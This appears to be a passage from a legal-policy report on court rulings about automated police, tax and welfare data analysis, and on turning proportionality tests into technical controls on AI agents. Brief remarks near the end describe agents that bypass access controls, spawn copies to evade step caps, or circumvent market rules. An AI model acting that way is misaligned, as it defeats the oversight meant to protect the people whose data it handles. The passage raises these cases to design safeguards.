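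For flights within the EU, the Court adapted the rule from *La Quadrature du Net*. A state may screen all such flights for a limited period if it faces a genuine terrorist threat, and its decision must be open to independent review. Otherwise it may screen only selected flights, such as those on particular routes or from particular airports, where indications justify it.

The directive allowed units to compare passengers with "relevant databases". The judges saw that this could cover almost any database, including those of intelligence services, and that units could use a booking as a starting point for data mining. Units would then build detailed profiles of people merely because they had bought a plane ticket. The Court therefore allowed comparison only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have put under alert. If a woman books a flight from Istanbul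 to Brussels, the unit may check whether she is wanted or her passport is stolen, but it may not run her phone number through tax records or a data broker's files.

Units may also test bookings against criteria that suggest involvement in a crime. A unit might, for example, look for passengers who pay in cash the day before departure, take an indirect route and carry no baggage. Units must target people who might reasonably be suspected, and must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. The criteria may not refer to race, religion, political opinions or other protected characteristics, and a neutrally worded criterion is also unlawful if it puts people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Units can, however, base criteria on how people prepare for and make their journeys. They must review the criteria regularly and use their experience to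 reduce false matches.

### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court concluded from this word that units may not use self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights.

The court added two reasons that go beyond the directive's wording. First, if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, an official cannot meaningfully check the match, and the human review that the directive requires becomes redundant. Second, the passenger would have difficulty challenging the result in court, especially as discrimination, and the Charter guarantees a right to an effective remedy. The EU legislature could not remove that right by amending the directive, so a version without the word "pre-determined" might well meet the same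 objection.

The scope of the exclusion is less clear. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary on the ruling, treats the passage as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, but the Court's wording refers to systems that can change their criteria without human intervention or review. A unit might train a model on ten years of smuggling cases, freeze it, and have an official approve it before use. Because the model no longer changes, it may fall outside that wording. But if it is a large neural network, the official may be unable to explain any particular match, and both of the Court's reasons apply in full.

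An AI agent built on such a frozen model would probably still fail the requirement of preset criteria, because it would decide for each booking which details look suspicious. The limit on databases would also bar it from searching for a passenger's name in any other files it could open. These two rules restrict an agent more clearly than the exclusion of machine learning does.

### Why most matches are wrong

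The judges had error figures for the screening from a European Commission review of the directive. In 2018 and 2019, staff individually checked the people the software had flagged and found that at least five out of six were false matches.

The error rate of five out of six applies only to the passengers the software flagged, and nearly all passengers passed through without a match. Even very accurate software can produce mostly false matches if the people it is looking for are rare.

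For illustration, we can assume that one in 100,000 of the 28 million travellers in the Canadian case, or 280 people, is involved in terrorism or serious crime. We can also assume that the software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved in a crime | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| Not involved | 28,000 | 27,971,720 | 27,999,720 |
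| Total | 28,252 | 27,971,748 | 28,000,000 |

The software is right about 99.9% of all passengers. Yet only 252 of the 28,252 people it flags are involved in anything, or about one in 112. The general formula is:

share of correct matches = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of people who are involved (the base rate), s is the proportion of those people whom the software flags, and f is the proportion of uninvolved people whom it flags. When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is even smaller. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, the software would still flag about 2,800 uninvolved people, eleven for each correct match. To bring false matches down to five in six, as in the Commission's figures, it could flag only about one uninvolved passenger in 22,000. For half the matches to be correct, it could flag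 only one in 111,000.

The Commission's ratio is much better than the one in the table, probably in part because it also covers comparisons with lists of wanted people. A match on a name and passport number is better evidence than a match with a pattern of behaviour.

The calculation also shows that an intervention threshold can make matches more reliable for the police. Suppose investigators first use specific facts to narrow the search to 1,000 people, of whom 50 are involved. The same software would then flag 45 of the 50 and about one person by mistake, so nearly all its matches would be right. The threshold also protects the uninvolved people it keeps out of the search.

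The Luxembourg judges wrote that false matches limited the screening's value, but they didn't conclude that it was unsuitable, since it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. They added that its suitability essentially depends on staff checking the matches properly. Without that human review, the measure might fail one of the easiest steps of the proportionality test.

### What the human review must include

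Staff at the passenger information unit must examine each match individually and without automated means. They may not pass a match on to the police if they find nothing to support a reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a crime the directive covers, or if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory.

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires member states to write clear rules for the human review of automated matches. They must also make sure that the unit has objective criteria for the review, so that two officials with the same match would look at the same things. The unit must document both the automated processing and the human review, and the state must give the unit enough staff and equipment.

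The police or other authority that receives a match may not rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If the software and the reviewer disagree, the authority must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

The judgment's rules on legal remedies are among its most demanding. Authorities need not reveal their criteria to the passenger during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. The unit's data protection officer must also have access to the criteria and databases.

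An authority could meet these requirements fairly easily with a list of fixed rules. With an agent, it would have to record which details the agent looked at for each passenger, what it did with them and why it produced a match. The agent's own explanation might not be enough, because the reviewer needs to know whether the explanation is accurate.

The Court assumed that officials who get clear criteria and enough time will catch the software's mistakes. Experiments on human reviewers have tested this assumption. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the Court recognised that a person who formally takes a decision may rely heavily on a machine's result.

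### How long the data last and who may see them

The directive let units keep everyone's records for five years, with names and other identifying details masked after the first six months. The Court allowed units to keep all passengers' records for those six months, since investigators may need time to find people they did not previously suspect. After that, a unit may keep a person's data only if objective evidence, such as a match that staff have verified, suggests that the person may pose a risk of terrorism or serious crime linked to air travel. The limit for those people remains five years.

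The police may ask for stored records later, but they need new circumstances that justify the request, because the passenger information unit has already screened everybody once. For serious crime, they need objective grounds for reasonably suspecting the person. For terrorism, it is enough that the data could contribute effectively to the particular investigation. A court or an independent authority must normally approve the request beforehand. The unit can't give this approval, since it works closely with the police and may borrow staff from them. A later check by the data protection officer does not replace prior approval, because the police have already seen the data by then.

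The Court applied purpose limitation more strictly than the German judges, who usually accept a new purpose if it is comparable in importance to the original. It treated the directive's list of purposes as complete, so a member state may not add general monitoring by its intelligence services. Nor may it keep the records in a database that officials can also consult for other purposes. The database rule removes the temptation to use the records for purposes that are already forbidden. It is directly relevant to platforms that merge many sources and rely on users or software to respect the purpose of each item.

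### Strasbourg: safeguards at each stage

The European Court of Human Rights has had fewer opportunities to rule on automated analysis. Its leading case on mass surveillance, *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), concerned British intelligence agencies that intercepted communications in bulk and then searched them. The court treats this as a four-stage process. First, the agencies intercept and briefly store communications and the data about them, discarding some immediately. Second, software searches the rest using selectors, such as an email address. Third, an analyst looks at the material for the first time. Finally, the agencies use the material, for instance in a report or by sharing it with another country.

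The British government argued that meaningful interference could occur only when the agencies selected communications for examination. The European Court of Human Rights held instead that the right to private life applies at every stage, although the interference becomes more severe as the process goes on. Like the German court in its ruling on number plates, it recognises an interference even when the software discards a person's data.

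Because the intrusion becomes more severe as bulk interception proceeds, the European Court of Human Rights required "end-to-end safeguards". It did not prohibit the practice, which it considered a valuable way to identify new threats. The British system failed because no independent body authorised the interception, agencies did not have to state the categories of selectors in warrant applications, and they could use selectors linked to particular individuals without prior internal authorisation. The judges unanimously found that the regime violated the right to private life, according to the Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

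In the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, some judges wanted to go further than the majority. In a separate opinion, they criticised it for giving too little weight to the interference at the first stage of bulk interception, which affects the most people. Their objection matters more as agencies become able to analyse more of what they collect. In 2021, an agency could store far more messages than its analysts could read, so most people whose messages were collected had little to fear in practice from the later stages.

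The four stages are also based on the assumption that software selects messages and people read them. An AI agent could choose the selectors, read the messages and draft the report in a single run. The Court has not decided whether an agent's reading counts as examination, which requires stronger safeguards, or as a more elaborate form of selection.

### Faces and fingerprints

In 2019, Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. Police found pictures of his one-man demonstration on the messaging service Telegram. *Glukhin v. Russia*, a summary on the Estonian human rights website Inimõiguste giid, recounts his complaint that the police identified him from screenshots with facial recognition software, collected footage from station cameras, and several days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. A Russian court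 convicted him of failing to give notice of his demonstration.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. He had endangered nobody, and the judges saw no "pressing social need" for a technology as intrusive as facial recognition. They were also concerned that its use could discourage other people from protesting peacefully. The court said that states using facial recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially when the software works live.

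The ruling in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not forbid facial recognition. Cocito (2024) emphasises that the Court considered the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. The case was easy on its facts, with a harmless protester and hardly any safeguards, so the judges did not have to say how detailed the rules must be. In April 2026, as the New Law Journal reported, two London judges found that the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition met the Convention's requirement of a basis in law.

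The closest recent ruling from Luxembourg concerns collecting data rather than analysing them. *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, traces the case to a climate protest in Paris in 2020. French police arrested a protester and wanted fingerprints and a photograph for their databases. Mazzantini (2026) reported that on 19 March 2026 the Court of Justice held that the police may not take such data automatically. heise online's *ECJ ruling* explains that officers must examine whether taking them is strictly necessary in the individual case, and that the state may punish a refusal only if the request was lawful.

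This requirement of individual reasons contrasts with the passenger cases, in which the Court let states collect everyone's records without such reasons. Biometric data are more sensitive than bookings, and they enter police databases under a person's name. The ruling could still restrict automated analysis indirectly, since software can't search for faces and fingerprints that the police weren't allowed to store.

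### Fixed exclusions and graded conditions

Under Germany's graded conditions, even a self-learning system can be lawful with a high enough threshold and suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice excluded such systems from air passenger screening, however serious the danger. A member state facing a genuine terrorist threat may screen every flight within the EU, but it may not let the software change its own criteria.

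The Luxembourg case law fixes only a few rules, such as the exclusion of self-learning systems and the ban on sensitive criteria. Which flights a state may screen and how long it may keep the data depend on the threat and the evidence against a passenger. The Strasbourg court was more flexible still, and in *Big Brother Watch* it assessed the British safeguards as a whole.

A fixed exclusion is easier to apply because an agency can ask a supplier whether the software changes its criteria by itself, and a court can check the answer without weighing anything. But an exclusion defined by technique may miss a model that no longer changes but is as opaque as a self-learning one. It also applies to a self-learning system even if it would flag fewer innocent passengers than rules written by officials.

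The two approaches also protect people at different stages. German thresholds apply mainly before the software runs. In the passenger cases, the software may run on every passenger, and much of the protection comes afterwards, when a person examines the matches. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office must follow both approaches because it is also the country's passenger information unit. It may not use a self-learning system to screen flight bookings, however grave the danger, but whether it may use one on its other files depends on the statute, the data and the facts it already has.

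## Other national courts: transparency, explanation and official discretion

Courts in several other countries have reviewed software that searches or scores people, much of it used by welfare and tax offices. Few of them set graduated thresholds like Germany's. A Dutch court stopped a fraud detection system because the state would not explain how it worked. Slovak judges found that no statute allowed the tax authority to score businesses, and English judges objected to how much discretion a police force left to individual officers. The welfare and tax rulings involve work most like the administrative work that most government AI agents do.

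### Secret risk scores in the Netherlands

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") was a legal instrument that let Dutch authorities link their files to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces it to a 2003 agreement between several agencies. The government later proposed a statute for it. Parliament passed the statute without debate, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had both complained that the proposal hardly limited which data could be used.

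The statute allowed 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, property, debts, benefits and pensions. For each project, a foundation replaced names with codes, merged the agencies' files and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and a total above a preset cut-off produced a potential hit. One sign the government mentioned was a bank balance that grew sharply within a year. The foundation then restored the names in the suspicious cases, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided who was worth investigating. Their risk reports stayed in a register for two years, police and prosecutors could ask for them, and nobody had to tell the people concerned.

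Civil society groups sued the state, and a trade union joined them. Dutch courts may not review acts of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty. The judges therefore tested the law against the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges agreed with the state on several points. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, since nobody disputed that welfare fraud cost at least half a billion euros. They did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked. They also found the statute's purpose specific enough and did not object to risk profiles as such.

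Secrecy was decisive in the case. The state called SyRI a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the claimants suspected data mining and deep learning. The judges could not tell who was right, because the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. The court assumed in the state's favour that it was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the statute did not rule it out.

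This secrecy made risk reports hard to contest and prevented the court from checking for discrimination. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The state pointed out that analysts checked the hits for errors, but the judges gave this little weight because the analysts' method was also secret.

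They also objected that each agency assessed whether a project needed that agency's own files, and that no independent body assessed all the files together beforehand. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraudsters. An AI agent that works across several ministries' files would raise the same problem, because each ministry might have a good reason to grant access to its own files without anyone having considered what the agent could learn from all of them.

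The Hague District Court set aside only the provisions on SyRI. Agencies could keep exchanging data to fight fraud under a neighbouring section of the same act, and the state did not have to publish its risk models or destroy the data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the judgment had limited immediate effects and that one can infer little from it about automated fraud detection in general.

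The judgment may leave room for secret models. The judges wrote that the law did not provide insight into the model "or at least" further safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight. A government could read this as permission to keep a model secret if an independent body with enough expertise examines it. That would satisfy the court's wish for verification, but it would not help a benefit claimant find out why an inspector has come.

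### Slovakia: a concrete purpose and an explicit statute

Slovakia's eKasa system sends every shop receipt from cash registers to a central database in real time. The tax authority used this data to rate the risk that each company posed, as Martin Husovec explains in a commentary on the ruling. Thirty-three members of parliament challenged parts of the law.

The receipts recorded what each business sold, where, when and at what price. If a customer gave an identifier, such as a loyalty card number, the shop had to send that too. The government argued that customers gave identifiers voluntarily and that these were not personal data. The Slovak Constitutional Court rejected both arguments in *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021). A shop that withheld an identifier risked a fine whatever the customer wanted, and the tax authority could find out who held a card by asking the shop.

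The customer identifier failed the legitimate aim test, which governments almost always pass. Officials had months to explain why they needed it but could offer only plans, such as a future online client zone. An internal document also mentioned a receipt lottery, but the lottery already ran without this data. The judges held that the state may not collect data just because it might need the data later. The concrete purpose must be clear by the time parliament passes the law, because otherwise officials could always invent one afterward.

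The Slovak Constitutional Court made the first step of the test much stricter by requiring a concrete aim, because a general one such as fighting tax evasion would have been easy to state. This brought purpose limitation into the first step. The identifier failed at that step, so the judges saw no need to weigh anything. A ministry that gave an AI agent access to a database in case the data proved useful would have difficulty passing this version of the test.

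The judges rejected the risk scores because no statute provided for them. The tax authority combined the receipts with other databases and rated how risky each business was, which helped officials choose whom to inspect. Citing a German ruling on number-plate scanning and the EU Court of Justice's opinion on transferring passenger data to Canada, the judges treated the rating itself as an interference with the right to informational self-determination, whatever happened to the business afterwards. They reached this conclusion even though officials still decided on each inspection, and they suspected that officials often would not correct the software's result.

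The judges held that a law that does not mention automated assessment cannot authorise it, and that managers in a tax office may not introduce it on their own. The judges knew few details of the software and said they did not need them, because the lack of a statute was enough to decide the case. The judges in The Hague did have a statute to review, so they had to ask how the software worked. Requiring an explicit statute is a useful safeguard against opaque software because a court can enforce the requirement even if the authority discloses nothing.

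Parliament may still allow risk scoring, but the Slovak Constitutional Court set out what the statute must contain:

- People must be able to learn that software has assessed them and to what extent, and must have an effective way to challenge errors.
- Independent overseers must examine the system both before and after the authority starts using it. The more complex the system, the deeper this examination must go.
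- The authority must document and log the system's use, and the officials who work with it must know its weak spots.
- Some public body or court must be able to order corrections and, in an extreme case, order the authority to stop using the system.

The judges did not want to rely on complaints alone, because individuals can't be expected to correct an authority's systematic errors through their own cases. They also held that an authority can't refuse access to necessary information by citing a supplier's trade secrets, and that it should consider this when buying the software. This would matter for agents that run on a private company's model.

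Formally, the judges struck down only the customer identifier. They upheld the rest by reading it narrowly, so that the tax authority may use the receipts only to enforce the cash register law. Other agencies may receive them only if parliament expressly allows it and provides independent oversight. Using the receipts to catch shops that open on public holidays, for example, would clearly be unlawful. The judges did not decide whether collecting every receipt in the country is proportionate, because the members of parliament had challenged only the inclusion of the seller's tax number and the customer identifier.

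### France: explaining, searching and reading

France's Constitutional Council can review a law after parliament passes it but before it takes effect. In three rulings, it has looked at algorithms that make decisions, algorithms that search public posts, and algorithms that monitor internet traffic.

The earliest ruling concerned a data protection law that let authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld this provision with conditions. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied in their case. An algorithm therefore may not be the sole basis for such a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority also may not rely solely on an algorithm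 whose main features must be kept secret. A person who appeals within the administration is entitled to a review that does not rely solely on the algorithm.

The Court of Justice of the European Union excluded self-learning systems from passenger screening four years later, partly for the same reason. The French rule applies to the whole administration but is easier to avoid. It covers only decisions that an algorithm takes alone, so an authority can use a self-revising system if an official makes the decision, even if the official nearly always follows the system's recommendation. The rule also permits a system to change over time if staff approve each change.

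The duty to explain would be harder to meet for an agent than the rule on self-revision. Suppose an agent refuses a housing grant after consulting four of ten available files. The authority would have to explain in detail why the agent consulted those four and how they led to the refusal. If it couldn't, it would have to leave the decision to an official.

In December 2019, the Conseil constitutionnel ruled on a finance law that allowed the tax and customs authorities, in a three-year trial, to collect what people post publicly on online platforms and search it for signs of offences such as undeclared business or smuggling. According to the Council's commentary on the case, opponents objected that people who expect the tax authority to read their posts will censor themselves. The Council agreed that the scheme affected privacy and freedom of expression, but upheld most of it because of its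 limits. The authorities could use only posts that users had deliberately published about themselves and that anyone could read without a password. They could not use facial recognition, and an official had to assess each case individually before any tax proceedings could begin.

The Council struck down one use, searching for people who had failed to file a tax return even after a formal demand. The tax authority already knew that these people had broken the law, so it did not need to search the internet to detect the offence. This is in effect a necessity test, and the use failed it because the authority already had this information in its own files. An authority that uses an AI agent will often face the same question, since agents can search many sources and may search some that add nothing to what the authority knows.

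The third ruling, of June 2025, concerned the intelligence services. Since 2015 they have been able to look for signs of threats by running algorithms on connection data, which show who communicated with whom and when. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a parliamentary body that oversees the services, reported that they had put eight such algorithms into operation since 2017 and that six were still running. Each takes about 18 months to design. The services set the criteria in advance and discuss them with an independent commission. A separate government body holds the data and immediately destroys everything that doesn't trigger an alert. The services can see the rest only with a further authorisation.

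During the parliamentary debate on a senators' bill against drug trafficking, the government tried to extend the technique to organised crime and to complete web addresses, according to a later amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale. The Constitutional Council objected to the addresses. A web address helps route a connection, but it can also reveal which page someone is reading. Analysing addresses on a large scale could therefore disclose the content of communications, which the technique is not supposed to touch. In *Loi Narcotrafic* (2025), the members of parliament Amirshahi and Regol welcomed this part of the decision but regretted that other measures had survived, including a power to activate people's electronic devices remotely.

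The existing safeguards were strict, but they were not enough to justify analysing web addresses, because the objection was to the kind of data. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement does not read the decision as a ban. It supported a 2026 bill that would limit the algorithms to defined types of addresses linked to a threat, such as those of terrorist propaganda. It rejected the alternative, which was to separate the routing part of each address from the rest, because it considered this technically unrealistic. The bill has a weakness, since software that looks for certain types of addresses presumably has to check all the others too. Under the German ruling on number plates, that would interfere with the rights of every user whose traffic it checks.

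### Who chooses the targets: Britain and Switzerland

From 2017, police in South Wales used live facial recognition at public events. The cameras could scan 50 faces a second, and the software compared them with a watchlist of usually 400 to 800 people. It almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned him twice, once in a shopping street and once at a protest outside an arms fair.

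In *Bridges*, of August 2020, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales held that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition lacked a sufficient legal basis because officers had too much discretion. The force's policies did not properly define who could go on a watchlist, which might include anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, and did not set criteria for where officers could put the cameras. The court also found that the force had not done enough to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not relieve the police of their duty to find out.

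Bridges lost on the balancing step. He argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, possibly half a million people. The court replied that a negligible effect on one person does not carry more weight because many others experience it too. German judges, by contrast, consider an interference more severe when it affects more people. This difference could decide a case about an AI agent that briefly opens millions of files and discards nearly all of them, because an English court might consider each effect negligible while a German court would treat the search as mass surveillance.

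The objection to discretion is also fairly easy to overcome. Germany requires the essential limits to be in a statute, but the English judges were willing to accept a policy written by the police themselves if it was precise enough. The Metropolitan Police won on this point with its own policy in the London case of April 2026. A force that loses can therefore rewrite its policy and resume.

A policy for an AI agent would have to settle similar questions, such as which people the agent may look up and which databases it may open. If the policy limits only what officers may ask for, the agent could have more discretion than the court was willing to leave to the police.

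In October 2024, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court reviewed a new police law in the canton of Lucerne. The law let the police record number plates automatically, compare them with databases and store them for up to 100 days. The court considered this a serious and disproportionate interference. It struck the provision down for that reason, and because cantons may not regulate criminal investigations, which are a matter for federal law. It also found too vague, and struck down, a provision that would have connected Lucerne's police database with those of other cantons and the federal government.

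A third provision allowed software that analyses serial offences such as burglaries. The Swiss judges let it stand but read it narrowly, so that it does not authorise self-learning systems. Lucerne needs a more specific law to use those. The German judges, by contrast, had assessed broad wording by the most intrusive use it allowed. The Swiss approach lets the police keep simple tools without waiting for a new statute. But people can't tell from the law's text what the police may do, and officers may not notice when a software update takes them beyond what the court allowed.

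### India: a national database that mostly passed

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. More than a billion people have one, and many need it to receive subsidised food and other benefits. Opponents argued in the Supreme Court of India that the state could trace people's lives through the records the system creates whenever it verifies someone's identity.

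In September 2018, four of the five judges applied the full proportionality test and upheld the core of the Aadhaar system. They found that delivering benefits to the right people was a legitimate aim, that biometric checks could help by exposing duplicate and invented identities, and that the opponents had not shown that a milder alternative would work as well. In the balancing step, they weighed the privacy of Aadhaar's users against the dignity and basic needs of the poor, who are often the same people. Because there were fundamental rights on both sides, the state was in a much stronger position than a police force that can cite only public safety.

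The majority considered the intrusion small because the system collected little information and did not record why someone was verifying their identity. The system also wrongly turned some people away, but the agency that runs Aadhaar put the accuracy of its biometric checks at 99.76%, and the majority thought it better to fix the failures than to abandon the programme. Among a billion people, however, a failure rate of 0.24% would affect 2.4 million, some of whom could be denied food rations as a result.

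The majority rejected several extensions of the system. It found it disproportionate to make everyone link their bank account to Aadhaar, because the rule treated all account holders as potential money launderers. It found that a similar requirement to link mobile phone numbers had no basis in law. It also stopped private companies from requiring the Aadhaar number under a contract, and cut the time verification records could be kept from five years to six months. But the state could still require Aadhaar for tax returns.

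Justice Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole act. He considered it unconstitutional for Parliament to have passed it as a money bill, a procedure that limits the role of the upper house. He also gave more weight than the majority to the risk that the number would allow the state to link separate databases and profile people. The majority mainly assessed what the system recorded at the time, as the English judges did in *Bridges*. Chandrachud's approach is closer to the German one, which considers what data could reveal once linked.

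The following table lists the requirement that decided each case and what the state could still do afterwards.

| Case | Decisive requirement | What the state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, SyRI (2020) | Transparency, and independent review of the combined data | Exchange data against fraud; use risk profiles with better safeguards |
| Slovakia, customer identifiers (2021) | A concrete legitimate aim | Try again with a law that has a concrete purpose |
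| Slovakia, risk scores (2021) | An explicit statute with safeguards | Use receipts to enforce the cash register law; resume scoring under a new statute |
| France, automated decisions (2018) | The ability to explain each decision | Let explainable algorithms decide alone; use self-revising ones to assist officials |
| France, online tax searches (2019) | Necessity | Search public posts for offences it does not yet know about |
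| France, web addresses (2025) | Protection of the content of communications | Run algorithms on connection data; propose a narrower law on addresses |
| Britain, *Bridges* (2020) | Limits on officers' discretion | Use live facial recognition under a more precise policy |
| Switzerland, Lucerne (2024) | Proportionality and federal powers for number plates; a clear legal basis for the shared database | Use simple software to analyse serial offences |
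| India, Aadhaar (2018) | The balancing step, which the core of the system passed | Require Aadhaar for benefits and tax returns |

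## The case for using these tests to limit AI agents

The best argument for applying the courts' tests to AI agents is that the German version already adjusts to more capable software. Its conditions depend on how much a tool can reveal about people and what may happen to them as a result, so a more powerful tool needs stronger grounds. A parliament can also decide how powerful a tool to allow by limiting its data and methods, and engineers can build those limits into the systems around an agent.

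### Severity as a choice

Under the Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 judgment on police data analysis, police with thin evidence may use only weak tools until they have the specific facts required for powerful ones. Bergemann and Kinz read the judgment as guidance for legislators and cannot understand why legislatures have made so little use of it.

The law does not have to name each new technology, because the Court judges a statute by the most intrusive use it permits, including uses that become possible later. Software that looks up a suspect, then his contacts, then their contacts, affects the same people whether its supplier calls it an agent, an assistant or a search function. The EU court's exclusion of self-learning systems lacks this advantage, because it may not cover a model that no longer changes.

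One doubt about using existing law for AI is that legislators wrote it for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules that stop human traders from manipulating financial markets. This doubt applies less to the German case law, which requires extra justification because software can link far more files than a detective can.

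According to the same work, legal concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to AI systems. This matters a great deal in criminal law but much less in proportionality review, where a judge assesses what a measure does to people and need not decide whether an agent intended anything.

There is also some evidence that a parliament can write a law of this kind. In its 2020 ruling on the counter-terrorism database, the Court upheld a provision on mining the data to prevent terrorist offences. Authorities could do this only for a specific project, if facts suggested that someone would commit such an offence and if they needed the data to clarify the individual case. The judges could uphold the provision only by reading it as requiring an identifiable danger. Apparently no authority had used the power, so although the case shows that such a law can survive review, it isn't evidence that the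 law helps the police.

### From legal factors to technical controls

Most of the factors in the German case law correspond to something an engineer can set. The last column of the table gives invented rules for a police agent that helps prevent burglaries.

| Legal factor | Control on the agent | Possible rule for a burglary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usable datasets | Access rights | It can open the force's own burglary files and the vehicle register, but no witness records, phone data or websites |
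| Number of matching steps | Cap on unattended steps | It stops after one step until an officer chooses whom to follow up |
| Ban on scoring persons | Limits on output | It lists matches with their sources and does not rate or rank people |
| Conditions on follow-up measures | Limits on tools that act | It can search and draft, but only an officer can request phone data or order an observation |
| Intervention threshold | Documented trigger before a run | It does not start until an officer has recorded the facts and the danger they point to |
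| Written reasons and publication | Logs and public specifications | It logs every file it opens, and the force publishes its datasets, tools and step cap |

Access rights are the easiest control to take from the judgment, because the Federal Constitutional Court suggested them. Its examples of suitable safeguards include storing datasets separately by purpose and granting access according to the purpose of a search. Hesse already gave different groups of users different rights on its platform. The Court considered this approach suitable in principle but did not count it in Hesse's favor, because no statute required it.

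An agent's access rights should belong to the individual run. An officer who handles burglaries on Monday and missing children on Tuesday needs access to both sets of files. An agent that works through the officer's account could open both on either day. If each run has its own temporary credentials, an agent working on a burglary can't open the missing-children files.

Separate credentials would also help when one agency uses another's data. Under the 2023 judgment, a police force that analyses data another authority collected and passed on is always changing the data's purpose, even if the data are now stored in the force's own system. A run that needs such data would therefore require a separate permission, which the software could request at that point. If Botta is right that a permanent data pool is itself a serious interference, the datasets would have to stay separate until a particular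 run needs them, because filtering the pool for each run would not prevent that interference.

A cap on steps is harder to apply to an AI agent. The Court wrote about "pre-programmed" matching steps, but an agent chooses each step during the run. Separate software would have to count the steps and stop the agent at the limit. The statute would also have to define a step. A workable definition is that a new step begins whenever the agent uses the result of one search as the starting point for another.

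The definition must also cover an agent's helpers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for laws that AI agents can follow as they act, covers agents created by other agents, copies of an agent, and several agents working together. Without a similarly broad rule, an agent allowed one step could start ten copies of itself, each allowed a step of its own.

Access rights, step caps and limits on tools do not depend on the agent understanding the law. If a database rejects the agent's credentials, the agent cannot get in, whatever it plans to do, unless it can bypass the access controls. Output limits are weaker because an agent forbidden to score people could still put the person it finds most suspicious at the top of a list, so the rule might have to require alphabetical order.

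Software can only partly enforce the trigger. It can check that an officer has filled in a form, but someone still has to judge whether "seen acting suspiciously" amounts to specific facts. If the form names the suspect, the expected crime and the interest at risk, the system can also use those entries to set which datasets the agent may search and how many steps it may take in that run.

### One suspect, three steps

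Suppose the police want to prevent further break-ins by a man they suspect of burglary. The agent starts from his record, which links to 20 other people, such as those who share his address or have travelled in his car. Each of their records links to 20 more. If b is the number of links per person and k the number of steps, then

people newly reached at step k ≤ b^k

The true number will usually be lower, because people who know the same man often know each other. The table also assumes that the software wrongly flags one person in 100.

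| Step | People newly reached, at most | Wrongly flagged | Who they are | Threshold that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Probably none | People directly linked to the suspect | Purpose limitation |
| 2 | 400 | About 4 | People linked to someone he knows | An identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest |
| 3 | 8,000 | About 80 | Almost all strangers to him | An identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest |

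The Court has never attached numbers to its three levels, so this is only one way to apply them. A detective could look up the first 20 people by hand in a day or two. If the files come from the same force and serve the same task, the software saves time but reveals little that the police would not have found anyway, which is how the Court describes the lowest level.

In an ordinary burglary case, the police can't realistically check 400 people by hand, and most of those people have probably never met the suspect. The police should therefore need more than an old suspicion. Messages between him and a friend about a particular house would be enough, because they point to a foreseeable break-in and to specific people. If the police fear that he will shoot someone, they could act on weaker evidence.

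At the third step the agent searches 8,000 people, the equivalent of a small town. It could map the relationships of thousands of them, and it would wrongly flag about 80. Burglary alone could never justify this, because the strictest level requires a threat to something like life or liberty. Even a threat to life might not be enough, because the police must largely confine the measure to the people involved in the danger, and it is hard to see how such a broad search does that.

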